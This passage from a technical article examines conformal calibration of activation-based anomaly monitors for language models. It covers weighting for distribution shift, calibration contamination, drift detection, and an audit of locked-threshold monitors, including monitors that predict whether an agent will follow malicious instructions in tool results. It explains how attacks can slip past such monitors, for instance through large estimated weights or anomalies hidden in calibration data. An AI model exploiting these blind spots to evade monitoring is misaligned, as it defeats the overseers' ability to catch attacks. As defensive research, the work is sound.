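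For example, suppose 900 of 1,000 calibration prompts are casual conversation and 100 are about programming, but in deployment the two kinds are equally common. Conversation prompts get a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56, and programming prompts get 0.5/0.1 = 5. A new programming prompt scores below two of the conversation prompts and eight of the programming prompts. Its ordinary p-value is 11/1001 = 0.011, but its weighted p-value is

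(5 + 2 × 0.56 + 8 × 5) / (5 + 500 + 500) = 0.046.

With unequal weights, the calibration set acts like a smaller one. Tibshirani and colleagues calculate its effective sample size as the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, which is 360 here instead of 1,000. Weighting also makes the smallest p-value a programming prompt can get about five times larger. With Bonferroni over 32 layers at a 1% target, a programming prompt can raise an alarm only with at least 15,995 calibration inputs, compared with 3,199 without weights.

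Tibshirani and colleagues tested the correction on 1,503 noise measurements of aircraft wing sections, resampling the test data to create a known shift. Intervals with a 90% target contained the true value 82.2% of the time without weights and 90.8% with the correct weights. The weighted results varied more between random splits of the data, by about the amount expected from the smaller effective sample size.

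Weights also cause a problem when the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure runs over a batch of inputs. With ordinary conformal p-values, a low p-value for one normal input suggests that calibration scores are low, which lowers the other p-values too. With weights, a low p-value can instead reflect which weights are in the calibration set, and the other p-values may then be higher. Jin and Candès prove that PRDS can fail for this reason. They give a modified procedure that controls the FDR with any number of calibration inputs, although Benjamini-Hochberg also kept the FDR within the limit in all their experiments.

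### What estimated weights cost

An engineer who doesn't know the weights can estimate them by training a classifier to distinguish calibration inputs from deployment inputs. If the classifier assigns an input a probability q of coming from deployment, the input's estimated weight is q/(1 − q). In the wing-section experiment, estimated weights gave 91.0% coverage, about as good as the correct weights.

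That experiment had only five input variables, whereas one layer of Llama-3-8B has 4,096 activations per token. Even with five variables, one of the two classifiers sometimes gave an input a probability of 1 of coming from the test data, which makes its weight infinite. Tibshirani and colleagues avoided this by limiting the classifier's probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99.

Jin and Candès show that if every estimated weight is within a factor γ of the true one, and the engineer estimated the weights on separate data, their procedure's FDR is at most about γ² times the target. For a 10% target, that limit is 14.4% when γ is 1.2 and about 40% when γ is 2. For a single input, a γ of 2 raises a 1% false alarm limit to 3.9%. The bound depends on the largest error for any input, which is likely to occur on rare inputs, where the classifier that estimates the weights has the least data and anomaly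 scores tend to be high.

### Harmless drift or the anomaly?

A more basic problem with estimating weights from deployment traffic is that the traffic may contain anomalies. The weights should compare normal deployment inputs with normal calibration inputs, but the classifier is trained on all the traffic. If attacks form a new cluster, the classifier learns to identify them as deployment inputs and gives them large weights. For example, an input with an estimated 0.99 probability of coming from deployment gets a weight of 99. If 1,000 calibration inputs have an average weight of 1, the input's p-value is at least 99/1,099 = 0.09, however strange its activations, so the monitor can miss the attack because of the correction.

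The deployment traffic and calibration data alone may not show whether a new kind of traffic is harmless, and a better classifier can't fix that. Suppose 2% of deployment traffic forms a cluster unlike anything in the calibration set. The cluster could be a harmless new use of the service or an attack. If the traffic would be the same in both cases, a monitor that has only the traffic and the calibration data will flag the same share of the cluster in both. Flagging more than half of a harmless cluster would put the false alarm rate above 1%, so a monitor that must stay within 1% in that case can catch at most half of the attacks if the cluster is malicious.

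Jin and Candès avoid the problem by assuming that a known weight function describes the shift in normal inputs. This is realistic if the engineer caused the shift. In their example, an analyst balances a reference set of normal transactions by including extra female customers, so the sampling rates give the weights exactly.

Otherwise the engineer needs outside information. A reviewer can read a sample of the cluster, or the company may know that it has just launched in Kenya. The engineer can also let the weights depend only on a variable that seems unrelated to the anomaly, such as language. Tibshirani and colleagues note that if a shift comes entirely from one simple variable, the weights depend only on how common its values are in the calibration and deployment data, which is much easier to compare than high-dimensional inputs. The null hypothesis then becomes that the activations are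 normal for an input in that language, so an attack that shows up only as an increase in Swahili traffic would go undetected.

### Calibrating each group separately

If the engineer can sort inputs into groups, Vovk's method needs no weights and ranks each new input only within its own group. Suppose a single threshold gives false alarms on 0.5% of conversation prompts and 5.5% of programming prompts. With nine conversation prompts for every programming prompt, the overall false-alarm rate is 1%. If the two kinds become equally common, it rises to 3%. With a separate 1% threshold for each group, the overall rate stays at 1% whatever the mix.

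The protection requires enough data in every group, as Angelopoulos and colleagues note for the corresponding prediction sets. With only 100 programming prompts, no p-value in that group can be below 0.0099, so a Bonferroni correction over 32 layers would prevent any alarm there. Weighting uses both groups' data but corrects only for the mix the engineer specifies.

Using a separate threshold for each group doesn't help if inputs change within a group, for example if programming prompts become longer. A group missing from the calibration data has no threshold, so the engineer has to decide in advance whether to pass its inputs or send them for review, and neither choice has a statistical guarantee.

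### Anomalies in the calibration set

A few anomalies in the calibration set hardly affect the false alarm bound, but they can destroy power. Suppose n₀ of the n calibration inputs are normal and the rest are anomalies. Ignoring the anomalies in the count of high scores can only lower that count. So the p-value is at least (n₀ + 1)/(n + 1) times the p-value that the normal inputs alone would give, and the false alarm rate at threshold t is at most

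t · (n + 1)/(n₀ + 1).

With 20 anomalies among 1,000 calibration inputs, a 1% limit on the false alarm rate becomes 1.02%. This holds whatever scores the anomalies get, as long as the normal calibration inputs are exchangeable with new normal inputs. Barber and colleagues also study contamination by an adversary and, under stronger assumptions, obtain a tighter guarantee than their general bound.

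Anomalies hidden in the calibration data can eliminate the test's power entirely. If ten are hidden among 1,000 calibration inputs and the threshold is 0.01, any new input that scores below all ten has a p-value of at least 11/1001 and cannot raise an alarm. Bonferroni is even more vulnerable. With 32 layers and a 1% target, three anomalies hidden among 10,000 calibration inputs are enough to prevent an alarm if they score higher than the new input at every layer.

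Deleting suspicious calibration inputs causes the opposite error. If an engineer removes the ten highest scores from 1,000 and all ten were normal, the 1% threshold moves from the 10th highest original score to the 19th, and the average false alarm rate rises to 1.9%. It is safer to have someone review the inputs and delete only confirmed anomalies.

Hidden anomalies also make it risky to refresh the calibration set automatically from recent traffic, even though refreshing follows harmless drift.

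### Detecting drift

Drift is easier to detect in the middle of the score distribution than in the tail. When Gaussian scores rise by half a standard deviation, the average p-value falls from 0.50 to 0.36, a drop of about 3.4 standard errors over 50 inputs. Over the same 50 inputs, a monitor with a 1% threshold would raise 1.7 false alarms on average instead of 0.5, an increase that an engineer could easily attribute to chance.

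A conformal martingale is an e-process that tests for drift by betting that the conformal p-values aren't uniform. Adding each new input to the calibration set after testing it makes these bets valid under exchangeability. An alarm then means the stream has changed in some way, but it doesn't correct the monitor's threshold.

A weighted conformal martingale bets on weighted p-values instead, so that an expected change doesn't trigger an alarm. For example, the engineer could use weights that account for the growing share of programming prompts. If each weighted p-value is valid given the earlier ones, large wealth is evidence of some other change. In practice, the cause could still be incorrect weights, a new harmless use or an attack.

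Fixed anchor inputs can separate changes in the model from changes in the traffic. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) develops this method for services in which one language model, the judge, scores another system's outputs. A falling score may mean that the system has become worse or that the judge has changed. To distinguish the two, the current judge regularly rescores a fixed set of outputs that people have already rated. Changes in the system can't affect these outputs, so an e-process on the gap between the judge's scores and the human ratings detects only changes in the judge. If this e-process and the main monitor both raise an alarm, the method attributes the change to the judge unless the e-process's alarm comes much later.

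In 60 runs with a new version of the judge, the method detected the change every time and never attributed it to the system. When Li gave the judge stricter instructions, which also disturbed the main monitor, the method identified the cause correctly in 110 of 120 runs. A common alternative, repeating a 5% significance test on a rolling window, raised false alarms on 75% of streams that had no drift.

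For an activation monitor, the anchors would be stored prompts. If their anomaly scores change by more than small numerical differences, the model, the detector or the software around them has changed. Running a single prompt before and after an update can reveal this without any statistics. If the anchor scores stay the same while scores on live traffic rise, the traffic has changed, but the anchors can't show whether that change is harmless.

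### Four monitors with locked thresholds

Gao's audit tests activation monitors with thresholds fixed before the test. It covers four settings:

- recognising high-stakes inputs, on the Models Under Pressure benchmark
- predicting whether Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request, before it starts to answer
- predicting whether an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B will carry out a malicious instruction in a tool result, on AgentDojo
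- predicting whether a browser agent will fail its task, on ST-WebAgentBench.

Gao compared monitors that use visible information, such as the prompt text, with monitors that use activations or both. Each threshold had to keep the false alarm rate at or below 5% or 10%, with 95% confidence. The table gives the results on test data.

| Setting | Monitor | AUROC | False alarms, 5% limit | Detected, 5% limit | False alarms, 10% limit | Detected, 10% limit |
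|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs | Visible information | 0.940 | 0.3% | 38% | 5.0% | 67% |
| High-stakes inputs | Both | 0.957 | 0.7% | 64% | 2.3% | 74% |
| Refusals | Visible information | 0.899 | 4.7% | 61% | 11.8% | 74% |
| Refusals | Both | 0.935 | 2.4% | 72% | 9.1% | 78% |
| AgentDojo | Visible information | 0.786 | 2.7% | 5% | 20.0% | 58% |
| AgentDojo | Activations, last token | 0.803 | 0% | 5% | 18.7% | 53% |
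| AgentDojo | Both | 0.799 | 0% | 3% | 20.0% | 58% |
| AgentDojo | Activations, averaged over tokens | 0.922 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| Browser agent | Activations, last token | 0.874 | no threshold | – | no threshold | – |

The AUROC of 0.922 comes from ranking single attempts, while in the other AgentDojo figures ten attempts at a task count as one unit. Activations clearly helped in the first two settings, but no monitor detected 80% at both limits, as Gao had required in advance. Gao distinguishes three reasons for failure.

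The browser agent had only 23 independent normal tasks for calibration, too few to set a threshold at either limit, so it had no usable alarm despite an AUROC of 0.874.

The refusal monitor had enough calibration data, but the scores of refused and answered requests overlapped too much. Even when Gao set the activation monitor's 5% threshold without the extra margin for 95% confidence, the monitor detected only 75% of refusals, so more calibration data would not be enough. Training the monitor for low false alarm rates helped at the 10% limit, where detection rose from 78% to 81% and false alarms fell from 8.7% to 6.7%, even though AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918. A similar attempt at the 5% limit reduced detection from 72% to 57%.

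Overlap also limited detection of high-stakes inputs, and the small calibration set probably did too. With only 69 normal inputs, the threshold for the 5% limit had to be the highest calibration score. The combined monitor's actual false alarm rate was only 0.7%. A larger calibration set would allow a lower threshold.

On AgentDojo, the thresholds transferred poorly from calibration to test data. Three monitors with a 10% limit on false alarms had rates of 18.7% to 20.0%. The excess depended on the number of attempts per task. When Gao recalibrated for five attempts instead of ten, the monitor using both sources had a rate of 10.6%. At the 5% limit, the monitor of visible information had a false alarm rate of 2.7% overall but 14.3% on tasks involving the messaging service Slack, where both of its false alarms occurred.

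Gao's conclusion that the calibration and test distributions differed assumes that the cases are independent, which is doubtful. The audit divides 583 cases into training, calibration and test sets, but Bhandari and Lingthep count only 96 user tasks in the part of the same benchmark they used, so several of Gao's cases probably share a user task. If cases with the same task tend to get similar scores, the 100 calibration cases contain less information than 100 independent ones, and a false alarm rate near 20% is less surprising. More distinct tasks would fix that problem, whereas a real change in distribution would require calibration data from the new distribution.
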